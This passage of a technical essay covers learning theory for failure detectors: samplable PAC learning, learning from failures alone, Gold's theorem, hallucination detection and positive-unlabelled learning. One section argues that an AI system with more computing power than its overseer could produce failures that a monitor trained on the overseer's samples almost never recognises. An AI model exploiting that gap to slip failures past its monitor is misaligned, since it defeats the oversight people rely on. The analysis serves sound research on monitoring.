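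To obtain L₁, they use a result by Itsykson and colleagues that a process with somewhat more time can produce strings that faster processes nearly always miss. They also need L₁ to be NP-hard, but their proof does not establish this, and there is reason to doubt it. If L₁ were NP-hard, there would be a fast conversion from satisfiable formulas to members of L₁. A sampler could then plant a solution in a formula, apply the conversion, and produce a member of L₁ every time, unless the conversion turned nearly all these formulas into a few short strings. The example still illustrates how a region that samplers miss can defeat a detector, but the claim that this happens for an NP-hard problem needs a better proof. The coin-flip theorem does not depend on this claim.

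### An experiment on database queries

The same paper reports an experiment on query containment, a problem that comes up when database software simplifies queries. Given two queries p and q, the task is to decide whether every result of p is also a result of q in every possible database. For instance, the answer is yes if p returns the rows of a table whose first two entries are equal and q returns all the rows. The version in the experiment is NP-complete, meaning it is both NP-hard and in NP.

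Yehuda and colleagues drew random pairs of queries, p and q, from a distribution in which p is contained in q about half the time. They labelled only a small seed set with Vampire, an automatic theorem prover, because it can take exponential time. They then made 99 more pairs from each seed pair, producing each one by applying up to three random rewrites to the one before. These rewrites cannot change the label. For example, one rewrite adds a condition to p when p is already contained in q. The extra condition can only remove results from p, so p stays contained in q.

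They trained five recurrent neural networks, which read the queries one symbol at a time, on 15 million pairs each. For the main test they made 500,000 pairs by rewriting a new seed set, and on these the networks averaged 94.2% accuracy. Accuracy was lower on two test sets that a solver labelled directly:

- One contained all 537,477,120 pairs in which each query has two conditions. Answering "not contained" every time would score above 90% on this set, because so few of its pairs are positive.
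- The other contained 250,000 pairs with ten conditions in p and eight in q. About half were positive, as in training, and the networks did even worse on it.

Yehuda and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to exploit some property of the way the pairs were generated. This is plausible, but the two test sets also differ from the training data in other ways. The seeds had at most eight conditions in p, so a pair with ten is at the edge of what rewriting could produce. The set of small pairs has a very different balance of labels. A test on fresh seeds, labelled by the prover and left unaltered, would have separated the effect of the rewriting from the effects of size and balance. The experiment does show that a score of 94.2% on freshly generated pairs did not indicate that scores would be lower elsewhere. The code-review team's 80% recall is the same kind of score, since it was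 measured on fresh planted faults.

Yehuda and colleagues recount that Ernest Davis had earlier raised a similar concern about a neural network for symbolic integration. Its developers generated solved problems by transforming random expressions. Davis argued that the resulting problems were not diverse, did not represent the difficulty of integration, and might give away the answer through the relative sizes of a function and its integral.

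### Whether NP and coNP differ

The coin-flip theorem depends on the unproven assumption that NP ≠ coNP. Proving it would also prove that NP differs from P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If P equaled NP, a fast solver could establish a "no" as easily as a "yes", so NP would equal coNP. P versus NP was still open on December 3, 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP, but he sees no good approach to a proof and does not expect to live to see one.

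AI systems have settled two related questions since October. One result disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis with an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in time that grows as 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)), which is less than exponential but far more than polynomial. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) says that the algorithm gives nothing new for other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because converting them to 3-SAT creates too many variables. Nor does it reduce the computation needed to produce labelled training data, since Szeider found that it amounts to exhaustive search on any formula that fits in a computer.

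The other result is Anthropic's proof in November that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It shows that computing the permanent of an n × n table of numbers takes more than a polynomial number of steps when each step can only add or multiply. Ordinary programs can also perform other operations. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proof gives no technique for handling these, so it leaves P versus NP open.

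The status of the assumption that NP ≠ coNP has therefore not changed since 2020. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that a hardness assumption many researchers relied on can be wrong, but it is not direct evidence against NP ≠ coNP. Neither statement was known to imply the other, because the hypothesis is about how long a solver has to run, while NP ≠ coNP is about how long proofs have to be.

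### Sampled tasks that remain hard

In this theorem, "easier" only means "not NP-hard", and such a task can still be infeasible. For example, in the encryption scheme based on squares modulo N, every ciphertext has a short proof of its label, but labelling ciphertexts is infeasible if the scheme is secure.

*Proof Complexity and Feasible Interpolation* (2025) generalizes this situation using disjoint NP pairs, which are pairs of sets with no member in common, each of which has short proofs of membership. The inputs an efficient sampler can output with label 1 and those it can output with label 0 always form such a pair. A pair is hard if no family of polynomial-size circuits separates the two sets. RSA encryption and the Diffie–Hellman method for agreeing on a secret key each yield a hard pair if they are secure. Nobody has proved that a hard pair exists, because a proof would again show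 that P ≠ NP.

Some problems in both NP and coNP have turned out to be easier than they looked. Finding the winner of a mean-payoff game, a two-player game on a network, was a standard example of such a problem with no known fast algorithm. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes an algorithm for it that runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is only a little above polynomial. So the difficulty of a task that comes from an efficient sampler can vary widely, and a detector might need only to read a single bit or might have to break a code.

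The theorem also requires labels that are never wrong. Someone could draw random formulas with 100 variables and 1,000 clauses and label them all unsatisfiable. The expected number of satisfying assignments is 2^100 × (7/8)^1000, so the chance of a wrong label is below one in 10^27. Errors would be too rare for any learner to detect, but the coin flips used to draw a formula do not prove that it is unsatisfiable, so the theorem does not apply. It also does not apply to training methods that use no labels, such as reinforcement learning with a reward that the computer can calculate directly.

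### Inputs that nothing efficient produces

Cases missing from the training samples only do harm if they turn up in deployment. Yehuda and colleagues accept that solving an easier sub-problem is enough for many purposes. For example, one form of image matching is NP-complete, yet machine learning does very well at computer vision. The customers, programmers or cameras that supply inputs in deployment also have limited computing power, so they won't produce an input that no efficient process can produce.

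Standard PAC learning requires a learner to succeed under every distribution, including ones from which no efficient process could draw even a single example. In samplable PAC learning, which Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton introduced in 1993, the learner only has to succeed under distributions that an efficient process can generate. *Samplability makes learning easier* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) measures the process by the size of a circuit that turns random bits into inputs. A distribution has size s if a circuit with s logic gates generates it.

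Their proofs use evasive sets, which are sets of inputs that small generators mostly miss. A generator can still have some members of any such set built into it and output only those. A circuit of size s can store about s/n strings of n bits. The definition therefore sets aside the k members that the generator produces most often. A set H is evasive for size s if, for every generator of that size, the remaining members have a total probability below ε.

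Large evasive sets exist because almost any sparse random set is evasive. We can choose a random set H by including each string independently with a small probability. Any fixed generator has at most k strings that it outputs with probability 1/k or more. The chance that it outputs the other strings in H with total probability ε or more is at most e^(−εk/6). There are at most s^(O(n+s)) circuits of size s, so if k is a large enough multiple of (s log s)/ε, it is very unlikely that any of them outputs its remaining strings in H with total probability ε or more.

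If a target function is 0 outside H and arbitrary inside it, every failure is a member of H, and knowing the label of one member doesn't help predict the label of another. The class of all such functions has a VC dimension equal to the size of H. With 200-bit inputs, H can have 2^100 members, so standard PAC learning would need an impossible number of examples.

Under a distribution of size s, memorising is enough. The learner stores the failures it has seen and answers 0 to everything else, so it can only err on members of H that were not among its m examples. The rare members contribute less than ε to the error. A common member with probability p contributes p(1 − p)^m on average, since it has to be absent from all m examples and then appear. This is never more than 1/(em), where e is about 2.718. With k common members,

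expected error ≤ ε + k/(em).

If k is a million and ε is 0.001, about 370 million examples reduce the bound to 0.2%. The distribution then rarely produces a failure that the detector has not already stored, even though the detector has learned nothing about failures in general.

This result partly addresses the worry about missing cases, because the overseer can ignore inputs that no efficient process can generate if the deployment inputs come from an efficient process. But the result also assumes that the learner's examples come from deployment and have correct labels, which the code-review team cannot arrange. The faults the team plants may leave out an everyday fault that a programmer could easily make.

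The target functions in this example are also unrealistically complex, because most functions that are arbitrary on a huge set have no small circuit. Blanc and colleagues prove a similar gap in the learner's running time for functions that small circuits can compute. Their proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that some large evasive set has a fast membership test. Either assumption would imply P ≠ NP, so both are unproved. Blanc and colleagues also describe samplability as a minimum requirement for realistic distributions, not a full description of them.

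### A slightly larger generator

Memorising can stop protecting a learner when the source of the inputs becomes somewhat more powerful. For every size s, Blanc and colleagues construct a class of target functions for which a learner needs a number of examples proportional to (s log s)/ε² under any distribution of size s. Under one particular distribution of size proportional to s × n × log s, the learner needs exponentially many examples, even to get its error down to 10%. Leaving constants aside, with n = 200 and s = 10,000, the larger generator has about 2,700 times as many gates, and the learner needs on the order of 2^99 examples. The theorem does not depend on any unproved assumption.

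The larger generator has a description of H built into it. A pseudorandom formula with a fixed seed gives the i-th member of H for any i, so the generator can pick a random i and output that member. Any group of up to about s log s members is independent, although the full set is no longer independent as it was when H was purely random. This is enough for the earlier counting argument to rule out every generator of size s. Blanc and colleagues extend the result to online learning, where an adversary chooses the inputs one at a time and the learner must predict each label before seeing it.

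A similar gap appears with adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly to make a classifier err. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) attached a digital signature to each input and had the classifier reject any input whose signature did not match. An attacker with limited computing power cannot forge a signature for an altered input, so such attacks raise the error rate very little, but an attacker with unlimited power can try every signature until one works. The result depends on cryptographic assumptions and an artificial task, and they leave open whether practical tasks such as image classification have the same property.

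Together, the two papers support an inference about an overseer monitoring an AI system, though neither discusses that case. Suppose the overseer can run generators of size s and the system can run generators a few thousand times larger. In the class that Blanc and colleagues construct, the overseer's failure sampler has to draw nearly all its outputs from a limited number of members of H. A detector that memorised these would have high recall on fresh samples from the same sampler. But the system could draw inputs evenly from all of H, which has about 2^99 members when inputs are 200 bits long. A detector that had memorised a trillion failures would recognise fewer than one in 10^17 of the system's. An overseer with less computing power than the system it monitors therefore cannot dismiss a kind of failure just because no process available to the overseer could have produced it.

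How much this matters in practice depends on what real failures are like. The constructed functions have no pattern for a learner to find, but ordinary faults often share features that a detector can learn from a few examples. A system that can produce unusual failures may also have no tendency to do so. An overseer could narrow the gap in computing power by having the system generate the training failures, but would then rely on the system to include the kinds that only it can produce.

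## Learning from examples of failure alone

Suppose the code-review team has its planted faults but cannot look at the incoming changes. However many faults it collects, the rule "every change is faulty" fits them all. This rule has perfect recall but is wrong about 9,800 of the 10,000 changes. A sample of failures can show that a rule is too narrow, because the rule misses some of them, but it cannot show that a rule is too broad. This is true even if planted faults have the same distribution as real ones, as this section assumes.

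The learner still knows the class of rules that contains f. An input must be a failure if it is flagged by every rule in the class that is consistent with the sample. Learning theorists call the set of such inputs the closure of the sample. A detector that flags only the closure never raises a false alarm, but whether it catches enough failures depends on the class.

### Rectangles and half-planes

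Plot each change by its length and the number of files it touches, and suppose f flags the changes inside some rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The closure of a sample is then the smallest such rectangle around it. This rectangle lies inside the true one, so it misses only failures in the border between the two. Mark off a strip along each side of the true rectangle that contains a share ε/4 of the failures. If at least one sampled failure falls in each strip, the border fits inside the four strips, and the detector misses at most a share ε of failures. The chance that m failures all avoid a given strip is (1 − ε/4)^m, which is at most e^(−εm/4). With probability at least 1 − δ, it is therefore enough to have

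m = (4/ε) ln(4/δ)

failures. The lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) give the same formula for training on both labels, although the smallest-rectangle rule ignores the negative examples. When 2% of changes are faulty, a detector that misses a quarter of the faults has an overall error of only 0.5%. Setting ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.05 gives 71 failures.

Suppose f flags every point on one side of a straight line. Half-planes have a VC dimension of 3, against 4 for rectangles, so they are no harder to learn from examples with both labels, but they are impossible to learn from failures alone. Take 10,000 possible changes whose points lie on a circle. A line can separate any one of them, p, from the other 9,999. Let f flag everything except p, and suppose that half of all deployment inputs are p and the other half are spread evenly over the rest.

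A learner that draws 100 failures sees at most 100 of the points, and it cannot tell p from the other unseen points. If the detector flags all the unseen points, it is wrong about p, which is half of all inputs. If it flags none of them, it misses nearly all the failures, which are the other half. Even if it flags only some, the error averaged over the possible positions of p is at least 49.5%. A larger sample fails in the same way on a circle with more points.

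Rectangles avoid this problem because any rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points of the circle contains all the others too.

### Intersections of rules

The closure is an intersection of rules, meaning the set of inputs that all of them flag. Intersecting rectangles gives another rectangle, but intersecting half-planes can give a polygon with any number of sides. Polygons can pick out any subset of a finite set of points on a circle, so the class of polygons has infinite VC dimension, while the class of rectangles has finite VC dimension. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) states the classical result that a class is learnable from positive examples alone if and only if the class of all finite intersections of its rules has finite VC dimension. When this condition holds, the learner can output the closure.

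In 1987 Natarajan characterized the classes for which a learner can avoid all false positives and still output a rule from the class. Geréb-Graus, in a 1989 thesis, gave a criterion for learners that may output any rule. *A Necessary Condition for Learning from Positive Examples* (Shvaytser, 1990) and *Learning Reliably and with One-Sided Error* (Kivinen, 1995) completed the characterization and bounded the number of examples needed. Shvaytser used a simple criterion to show that positive examples are not enough for the majority function or even for a neural network with a single threshold unit.

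Lee and colleagues call the overall picture largely negative. They also show in an appendix that the impossibility remains even when at least half of all inputs are positive, so the difficulty does not come from failures being rare.

*What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) gives the condition for learning from positive examples when inputs are made of n yes-or-no attributes: the VC dimension of the rules' intersections must grow no faster than a fixed power of n. Rules that flag a change when it has every attribute on some list meet this condition, because intersecting two of them gives a rule of the same kind with the two lists combined. Linear threshold rules don't meet it, even though their own VC dimension is only n + 1. For any input, some threshold rule excludes only that input, so intersections of these rules can pick out any set of inputs and have VC dimension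 2^n. When n = 20, the VC dimension is 21 for the threshold rules and more than a million for their intersections.

The condition is also hard to meet when there is more than one kind of failure. Suppose a change is faulty if it is shorter than some length a or longer than some length b. For any single length, a rule of this form can flag every other length, so the circle argument applies again. The sound changes, however, lie in a single interval, so a learner that saw only sound changes could easily learn the same boundary. Examples of one label can therefore be enough to learn a rule even when examples of the other are useless.

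Proper learning requires the detector to belong to the same class as f, so a proper learner of half-planes has to output a half-plane. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues proved that a proper learner exists exactly when the class has finite VC dimension and, for any sample, there is a list of fitting rules, of a length that does not depend on the sample, in which only a small fraction of the rules flag any given input outside the closure. The learner picks a rule from the list at random, so it is unlikely to flag any particular sound input. This result answered a question open since Natarajan's paper and refuted Natarajan's conjectured answer. For deterministic learners, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, describe a class of VC dimension two for which the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute that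 a proper learner exists. Their class needs an enormous infinite domain, so an overseer has little reason to worry about it.

### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied a learner that may see any number of examples but must end up exactly right. An adversary chooses a set K, called a language, from a known list of candidates. It then lists all the members of K one at a time, in any order. After each example the learner guesses which candidate is K, and it identifies K in the limit if all its guesses are correct from some point on. The learner can check whether an item belongs to any given candidate, but it cannot ask whether an item belongs to K, and it sees only members of K.

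Gold proved that this is impossible in general, even when the candidates are the languages that finite automata recognise. In 1980 Angluin characterised the lists of candidates for which it is possible, and few qualify. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove the impossibility using sets of integers in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). In a simplified version, the candidates are the set of all integers and, for each s = 0, 1, 2, …, the set of integers from −s upwards.

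The adversary lists 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "the integers from 0 upwards". It then lists −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "the integers from −1 upwards", then lists −2, and so on. The learner must eventually make each of these guesses, because otherwise the adversary would go on listing larger numbers forever and the missing guess would be correct. The adversary therefore lists every integer, so K is the set of all integers and the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

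The same candidates are easy to learn in the PAC sense. The learner outputs every integer from the smallest in its sample upwards, and this rule will rarely miss a fresh example. So although Gold's theorem rules out ever settling on the exact boundary, it does not rule out a detector with a small error rate.

### Generating members without identifying the set

Kleinberg and Mullainathan required less than identification. The learner outputs one item at each step, and from some point on every output must be an unseen member of K. This is easy with the sets of integers, because the learner can output the number after the largest one listed so far, which belongs to K whichever candidate K is. They proved that some learner succeeds for every countable list of infinite candidate sets, including lists for which identification is impossible.

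A learner can fail if it always outputs a new member of the first candidate on the list that contains all the examples. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that if a larger set containing K comes earlier on the list, no member of K ever rules it out, so the learner stays with it forever. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm instead keeps a sequence of candidates that fit the examples, each contained in the ones before it. According to the summary in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), it outputs a new item from the last set in this sequence among the candidates considered so far. K eventually joins the sequence, and every set after it is contained in K, so the outputs are then valid even though the algorithm never learns which set is K.

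All the examples in this result are members of the target set K, which could be the set of faulty programs. A learner shown only faulty programs could then eventually produce new ones without being able to recognise them in general. Its coverage might be poor, since Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that the sets the algorithm draws from can become increasingly thin parts of K. They describe a tension between producing valid outputs and covering the full range of them. For an infinite list of candidates, the theorem also gives no limit on how many examples the learner needs before its outputs are reliable.

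### Detecting hallucinations

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applies Gold's setting to detecting false statements by language models. K is the set of correct statements, and G is the set of statements a model can produce. The detector sees the members of K one at a time, can check whether any given statement is in G, and must eventually settle on the right answer about whether G contains anything outside K. Karbasi and colleagues call the examples positive because they show correct behaviour, the opposite of the code-review team's examples.

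They proved that such a detector exists exactly when K is identifiable in the limit. A learner that has identified K can detect hallucinations by comparing the model's statements with K. Conversely, a learner can use a detector to identify K. Correct statements eventually rule out every candidate that omits part of K, but they never rule out one that contains all of K and other statements too. The learner can run the detector on each remaining candidate as if it were a model's output, and the detector eventually rejects those that are too large. Since identification is impossible for most lists of candidates, so is detection from correct statements alone.

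Detection becomes possible for every countable list if the detector instead sees every possible statement, each labelled correct or incorrect. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as it sees a statement that is labelled incorrect and belongs to G. Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training on expert feedback. However, their method ignores the statements labelled correct, and it works only because the detector eventually sees every error with its label. It detects errors by storing them and never has to judge a statement it has not seen labelled.

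A real overseer has a finite sample of failures and has to judge inputs outside it. Failures can show that a rule for correct behaviour accepts too much, which correct examples can never do. But the rule "nothing is correct" fits every list of failures, and only an example of correct behaviour rules it out. Unless the class of rules is as restricted as the rectangles, labelled failures therefore help a learner generalise only when it also has examples of correct behaviour or some other information about the inputs that are not failures.

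### A reference sample that covers deployment

The extra information does not have to be labelled. Denis (1998), in *PAC Learning from Positive Statistical Queries*, argued that learning from positive examples requires further information about the distribution of inputs, and proposed unlabelled examples as the source. Lee and colleagues showed that these can come from a different distribution, provided it covers deployment. They call their approach smoothed analysis. The learner receives real failures together with unlabelled inputs from a reference distribution D. If D* is the deployment distribution, the condition is that for every set S of inputs,

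D*(S) ≤ (1/σ) · D(S)^(1/q),

for known constants σ between 0 and 1 and q ≥ 1. With q = 1 and σ = 1/2, any group that makes up 10% of deployment makes up at least 5% of the reference sample. A team could meet this condition with a collection of changes of which half came from its own deployment and half from anywhere else. The condition allows the reference to contain inputs that never occur in deployment, but it does not allow the reverse.

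This is enough to defeat the circle example. Half of all deployment inputs in that example are the sound change p, so with these constants p makes up at least a quarter of the reference sample. The learner sees p repeatedly in the reference sample but never among the failures.

Under this condition, every class of finite VC dimension d is learnable with error ε and confidence 1 − δ from about

n = (d + log(1/δ)) / (εσ)^(2q)

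failures and the same number of reference inputs, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For half-planes with ε = 0.005, δ = 0.05, σ = 1/2 and q = 1, this is roughly a million of each. A weaker guarantee of coverage is expensive: with q = 2, the denominator alone multiplies the count by about 26 billion instead of 160,000. If q = 1 and no group of inputs is much rarer in deployment than in the reference, the number grows only as 1/ε, as it does in ordinary PAC learning.

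### Why ordinary error minimization fails

A common approach treats all the unlabelled inputs as sound and chooses the rule with the fewest errors. This can fail when the reference inputs differ from those seen in deployment. Suppose each rule flags changes within a range of lengths, and every change over 100 lines is faulty. The team has 100 faulty changes and 100 reference changes, distributed as follows.

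| Length of change | Faults | Reference changes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 lines | 0 | 40 |
| 101 to 500 lines | 80 | 10 |
| Over 500 lines | 20 | 50 |

The true rule flags 60 reference changes, all of which count as errors. A rule that flags only changes of 101 to 500 lines misses 20 faults and flags 10 reference changes, for a total of 30 errors. Minimizing errors therefore favours the second rule, even though it misses a fifth of the faults, and collecting more data in the same proportions does not change this. If half of all deployment changes are faulty, the example satisfies the smoothness condition with q = 1 and σ = 1/4.

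Lee and colleagues instead use a method they call pessimistic error minimization. It considers only rules that flag every sampled failure and picks the one that flags the fewest reference inputs. In the example, the chosen rule has to cover both groups of faults, and it excludes the 40 short changes.

One round of this is not always enough. Lee and colleagues give an example in which each rule flags everything on one side of a point on a line. The failures are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the reference inputs from −2 to 2. The true rule might flag inputs of at least −1, with deployment inputs running from −2 to 1, or it might flag inputs of at most 1, with deployment inputs running from −1 to 2. The data are the same in both cases, so whichever rule the learner picks, it could be wrong on a third of deployment inputs.

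The algorithm solves this by repeating the search. If the first rule is "at least −1", the algorithm discards the reference inputs below −1 and searches again with the rest. The second search picks "at most 1", because that rule now excludes the most reference inputs. The final detector flags only the inputs that both rules flag, which form the interval from −1 to 1, and it is correct in both cases. This interval is not in the original class, and the example shows that no proper learner could succeed.

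In general, the algorithm runs T = 1/(σε)^q rounds, which is 400 with the constants used for half-planes. The argument that this is enough has three steps.

1. No round discards more reference inputs than the one before, since a rule that could do so would have been the better choice earlier. The last round therefore discards at most a share 1/T of the reference sample.
2. The true rule flags every sampled failure, so it was available in the last round and would have discarded no more than the chosen rule did. At most a share 1/T, or (σε)^q, of the reference sample is therefore both sound and flagged by the final detector.
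3. With enough samples, about the same share holds for the reference distribution itself. The smoothness condition then limits the corresponding share of deployment inputs to about (1/σ) · σε = ε.

Each of the T rules flags every sampled failure, so each misses very few failures overall, and the sample is large enough to keep their combined misses below about ε. Limiting the number of rounds also limits how many rules the detector intersects. Polygons, for example, have infinite VC dimension unless their number of sides is capped, say at 400.

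The sample bound does not limit computing time. Lee and colleagues also give a faster algorithm for rules that low-degree polynomials approximate well, but it needs a known lower limit on the failure rate, and its running time typically grows exponentially with 1/ε.

An overseer with only failures and a reference sample also cannot check σ and q, because both depend on deployment inputs it has not seen. If the reference lacks a common kind of sound change, the detector may flag every change of that kind. Using unlabelled deployment inputs as the reference avoids this risk, since they satisfy the condition with σ = q = 1.

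## Learning from failures and unlabelled data

The code-review team can compare its planted faults with the 10,000 incoming changes. Researchers call learning from these two kinds of data positive-unlabelled (PU) learning. Most PU methods assume representative sampling, where sampled failures have the same distribution as real ones. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, named this assumption "selected completely at random", or SCAR. For the team, it means that planted faults are as varied as real ones and just as hard to catch. We assume for now that this is true.

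### Calculating the error without any sound examples

Let q be the share of unlabelled inputs that a detector flags, and m the share of sampled failures that it misses. Under representative sampling, it misses the same share of real failures. The failures it misses then make up αm of all deployment inputs, and those it catches make up α(1 − m). Its other flags, q − α(1 − m), are false alarms. Adding the false alarms to the misses gives

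error = q − α(1 − m) + αm = q − α + 2αm.

The team can use this formula without certifying any change as sound. Its detector flags 3% of incoming changes and misses 20% of planted faults. With α = 2%, the detector's error is 0.03 − 0.02 + 2 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 1.8%, which matches the earlier count of 40 missed faults and 140 false alarms. The detector's precision, the share of flags that are real faults, is 160/300, or 53%.

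If the team measured recall on 100 fresh planted faults, the 80% estimate has a standard error of four percentage points. The formula multiplies recall by 2α, so changing recall by one standard error changes the estimated error by only 0.16 points. The effect on the estimated number of missed faults is larger, with a range of about 32 to 48 for one standard error either way.

The 2% error of a detector that never flags anything is barely worse than 1.8%, although such a detector catches nothing. Raw error counts a false alarm and a missed fault equally, which rarely matches what an overseer cares about. If a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, the cost per input, measured in false alarms, is

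cost = q − α + (k + 1)αm.

A lower threshold might flag 1,000 changes and catch 190 of the faults. The table compares the three options for k = 50.

| Detector | Missed faults | False alarms | Total errors | Cost at k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 200 | 0 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Flags 300 changes | 40 | 140 | 180 | 2,140 |
| Flags 1,000 changes | 10 | 810 | 820 | 1,310 |

The third detector makes more than four times as many errors as the first, but it has by far the lowest cost of the three if a missed fault is expensive enough. When failures are rare, the choice of k can therefore matter more than the difference in raw errors between two detectors.

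If the team can inspect only 300 changes, it can compare detectors without knowing α or k. With q fixed at 3%, the detector that misses the fewest planted faults has the lowest error and the lowest cost at any failure rate.

### Ranking inputs by their chance of failure

A simple way to train a detector is to have it tell sampled failures from unlabelled inputs. This looks wrong, because some of the unlabelled inputs are failures too, but Elkan and Noto proved that it gives the right ranking. Let x stand for the features that the detector sees, so that two changes with the same x can have different true labels y. In their setting, the overseer finds its failures among the deployment inputs, and each failure has the same chance c of receiving a label. Let s = 1 mean that an input has a label. Only failures receive one, so

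Pr(s = 1 | x) = Pr(y = 1 | x) · Pr(s = 1 | x, y = 1) = c · Pr(y = 1 | x).

A classifier that correctly estimates the chance that an example is labelled therefore gives scores that are c times the chance of failure. Because c is the same for every example, the scores rank examples in the same order as their chances of failure.

A similar argument covers planted faults, which the team makes separately. Suppose it mixes 1,000 planted faults with the 10,000 incoming changes. The odds that a change with features x came from the planted set are

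(1,000/10,000) × Pr(y = 1 | x)/α.

If half the changes with certain features are faulty, the odds are 0.1 × 0.5/0.02 = 2.5. If none of them are, the odds are zero. The ranking is again correct, but the usual threshold of even odds now corresponds to a 20% chance of a fault. With only 200 planted faults, even odds would correspond to a 100% chance. The detector's threshold should not depend on how many faults the team happens to plant, so the team has to set it separately.

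In their own setting, Elkan and Noto recover the probabilities by estimating c as the average of the classifier's scores over labelled failures kept out of training. In one demonstration, they drew 500 positive and 1,000 negative points and labelled a fifth of the positives. Using 20 labelled points, they estimated c as 0.193, close to the true 0.2. The method works only if every failure can be identified from its features. If some failures have the same features as sound inputs, their scores are below c, so the average underestimates c.

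They also use c to weight the unlabelled inputs. If 40 of 100 changes with the same features are faulty and c is 0.25, an average of ten of the faulty ones receive labels. That leaves 90 unlabelled changes, 30 of them faulty, so the training procedure counts each of the 90 as one-third faulty and two-thirds sound.

### The unbiased risk estimator

A detector can also learn by minimizing an estimate of its own error. Counting errors gives a function that changes in jumps, so training procedures replace the count with a smooth loss. Write ℓ₁ for the loss on an input whose correct label is 1, and ℓ₀ for the loss if the correct label is 0. Du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama estimated the average loss on deployment inputs as

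α × (average ℓ₁ on sampled failures) + (average ℓ₀ on unlabelled inputs) − α × (average ℓ₀ on sampled failures).

The second term treats every incoming change as sound, which wrongly penalizes high scores on the real faults. The third term subtracts the expected size of this penalty. If each error counts as 1 and everything else as 0, the expression becomes q − α + 2αm again. The estimator is unbiased, so for any fixed detector it is correct on average over random samples.

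The choice of loss affects how easy the minimization is. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, recount that a 2014 version required losses for which ℓ₁ + ℓ₀ = 1. These make the problem non-convex, so training can settle on a suboptimal solution. In 2015 du Plessis and colleagues showed that other losses, including the logistic loss, avoid this for linear detectors. With these losses, ℓ₁ − ℓ₀ is linear in the score, so the subtraction adds no local minima.

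Unlabelled data can even be worth more than certified sound examples. Kiryo and colleagues cite a comparison of error guarantees for PU learning and ordinary learning from the same number of failures. Under mild conditions, PU learning has the better guarantee when

α/√n_P + 1/√n_U < (1 − α)/√n_N,

where n_P, n_U and n_N are the numbers of failures, unlabelled inputs and certified sound inputs. With α = 2%, 100 faults and 10,000 unlabelled changes, the left side is 0.012. Ordinary learning would then need about 6,700 certified sound changes to match the guarantee. The comparison concerns upper bounds on error, so actual detectors may not follow it exactly.

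### Overfitting and the non-negative correction

The unbiased estimator can be far from the true error when a flexible model is trained to minimize it. Suppose a neural network memorizes the planted faults in its training set and flags exactly those. Then q = 0 and m = 0, so the formula gives an error of −2%. The true error is 2%, because the network misses every real fault. If the loss has no upper limit, training can keep lowering the estimate indefinitely.

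The impossible value comes from the estimated false alarms, q − α(1 − m), which should never be negative. Kiryo and colleagues replace this part of the loss with zero whenever it is. In practice they train on small batches, and when the estimate for a batch is negative, the algorithm takes a step that raises it, which partly undoes the overfitting. The corrected estimator is slightly too high on average, but for a fixed detector with some false-alarm loss, this bias shrinks exponentially as the sample sizes grow.

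In the first test of the correction, a network was trained to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled ones. With the unbiased estimator, the training loss became negative and the test loss ended higher than that of a network trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits. The corrected version ended with the lowest test loss of the three. In larger experiments on four datasets, with 1,000 positives each, it beat ordinary training with a limited number of negatives on three datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth.

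Between 40% and 50% of the inputs in those experiments were positive, so the results are weak evidence about failures as rare as the team's. The correction also doesn't reveal when a detector has memorized its examples. In the example above, it raises the estimated error from −2% to zero, which is still wrong. Fresh planted faults would expose the problem, because the network would miss them all and the formula would then give an error of 2%.

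### Recent benchmarks

Another family of methods estimates the hidden labels. *A Closer Look to Positive-Unlabeled Learning from Fine-grained Perspectives* (Dai, Hou and colleagues, 2025) treats this "disambiguation" as one of two basic approaches to PU learning. An early example hides some labelled failures among the unlabelled inputs as "spies" and trains a classifier that treats the mixture as sound. Unlabelled inputs that score lower for failure than the spies are probably sound, so a second classifier can use them as negative examples.

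Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, compared 17 algorithms on four datasets and found that none was best overall. On one task made from the CIFAR-10 image collection, the recent method Dist-PU reached 87.1% accuracy and the older unbiased estimator 85.9%. When they divided the same images into positives and negatives differently, Dist-PU fell to 72.6% and the unbiased estimator to 77.2%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PU-Bench*, ran 2,880 evaluations of 18 methods and also found trade-offs, including between performance and the amount of computation required.

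These accuracies correct a mistake in earlier comparisons, which left the labelled failures out of the unlabelled pool. Suppose the team finds 100 of the 200 real faults and removes them from the pool. The remaining 9,900 changes have a failure rate of 1.01%, but the unbiased estimator assumes 2%. Wang and colleagues put the labelled failures back into the pool during training, which raised the unbiased estimator's accuracy on the first CIFAR-10 task from 80.2% to 85.9%. The team should not add planted faults to the pool, because they were never part of the incoming stream.

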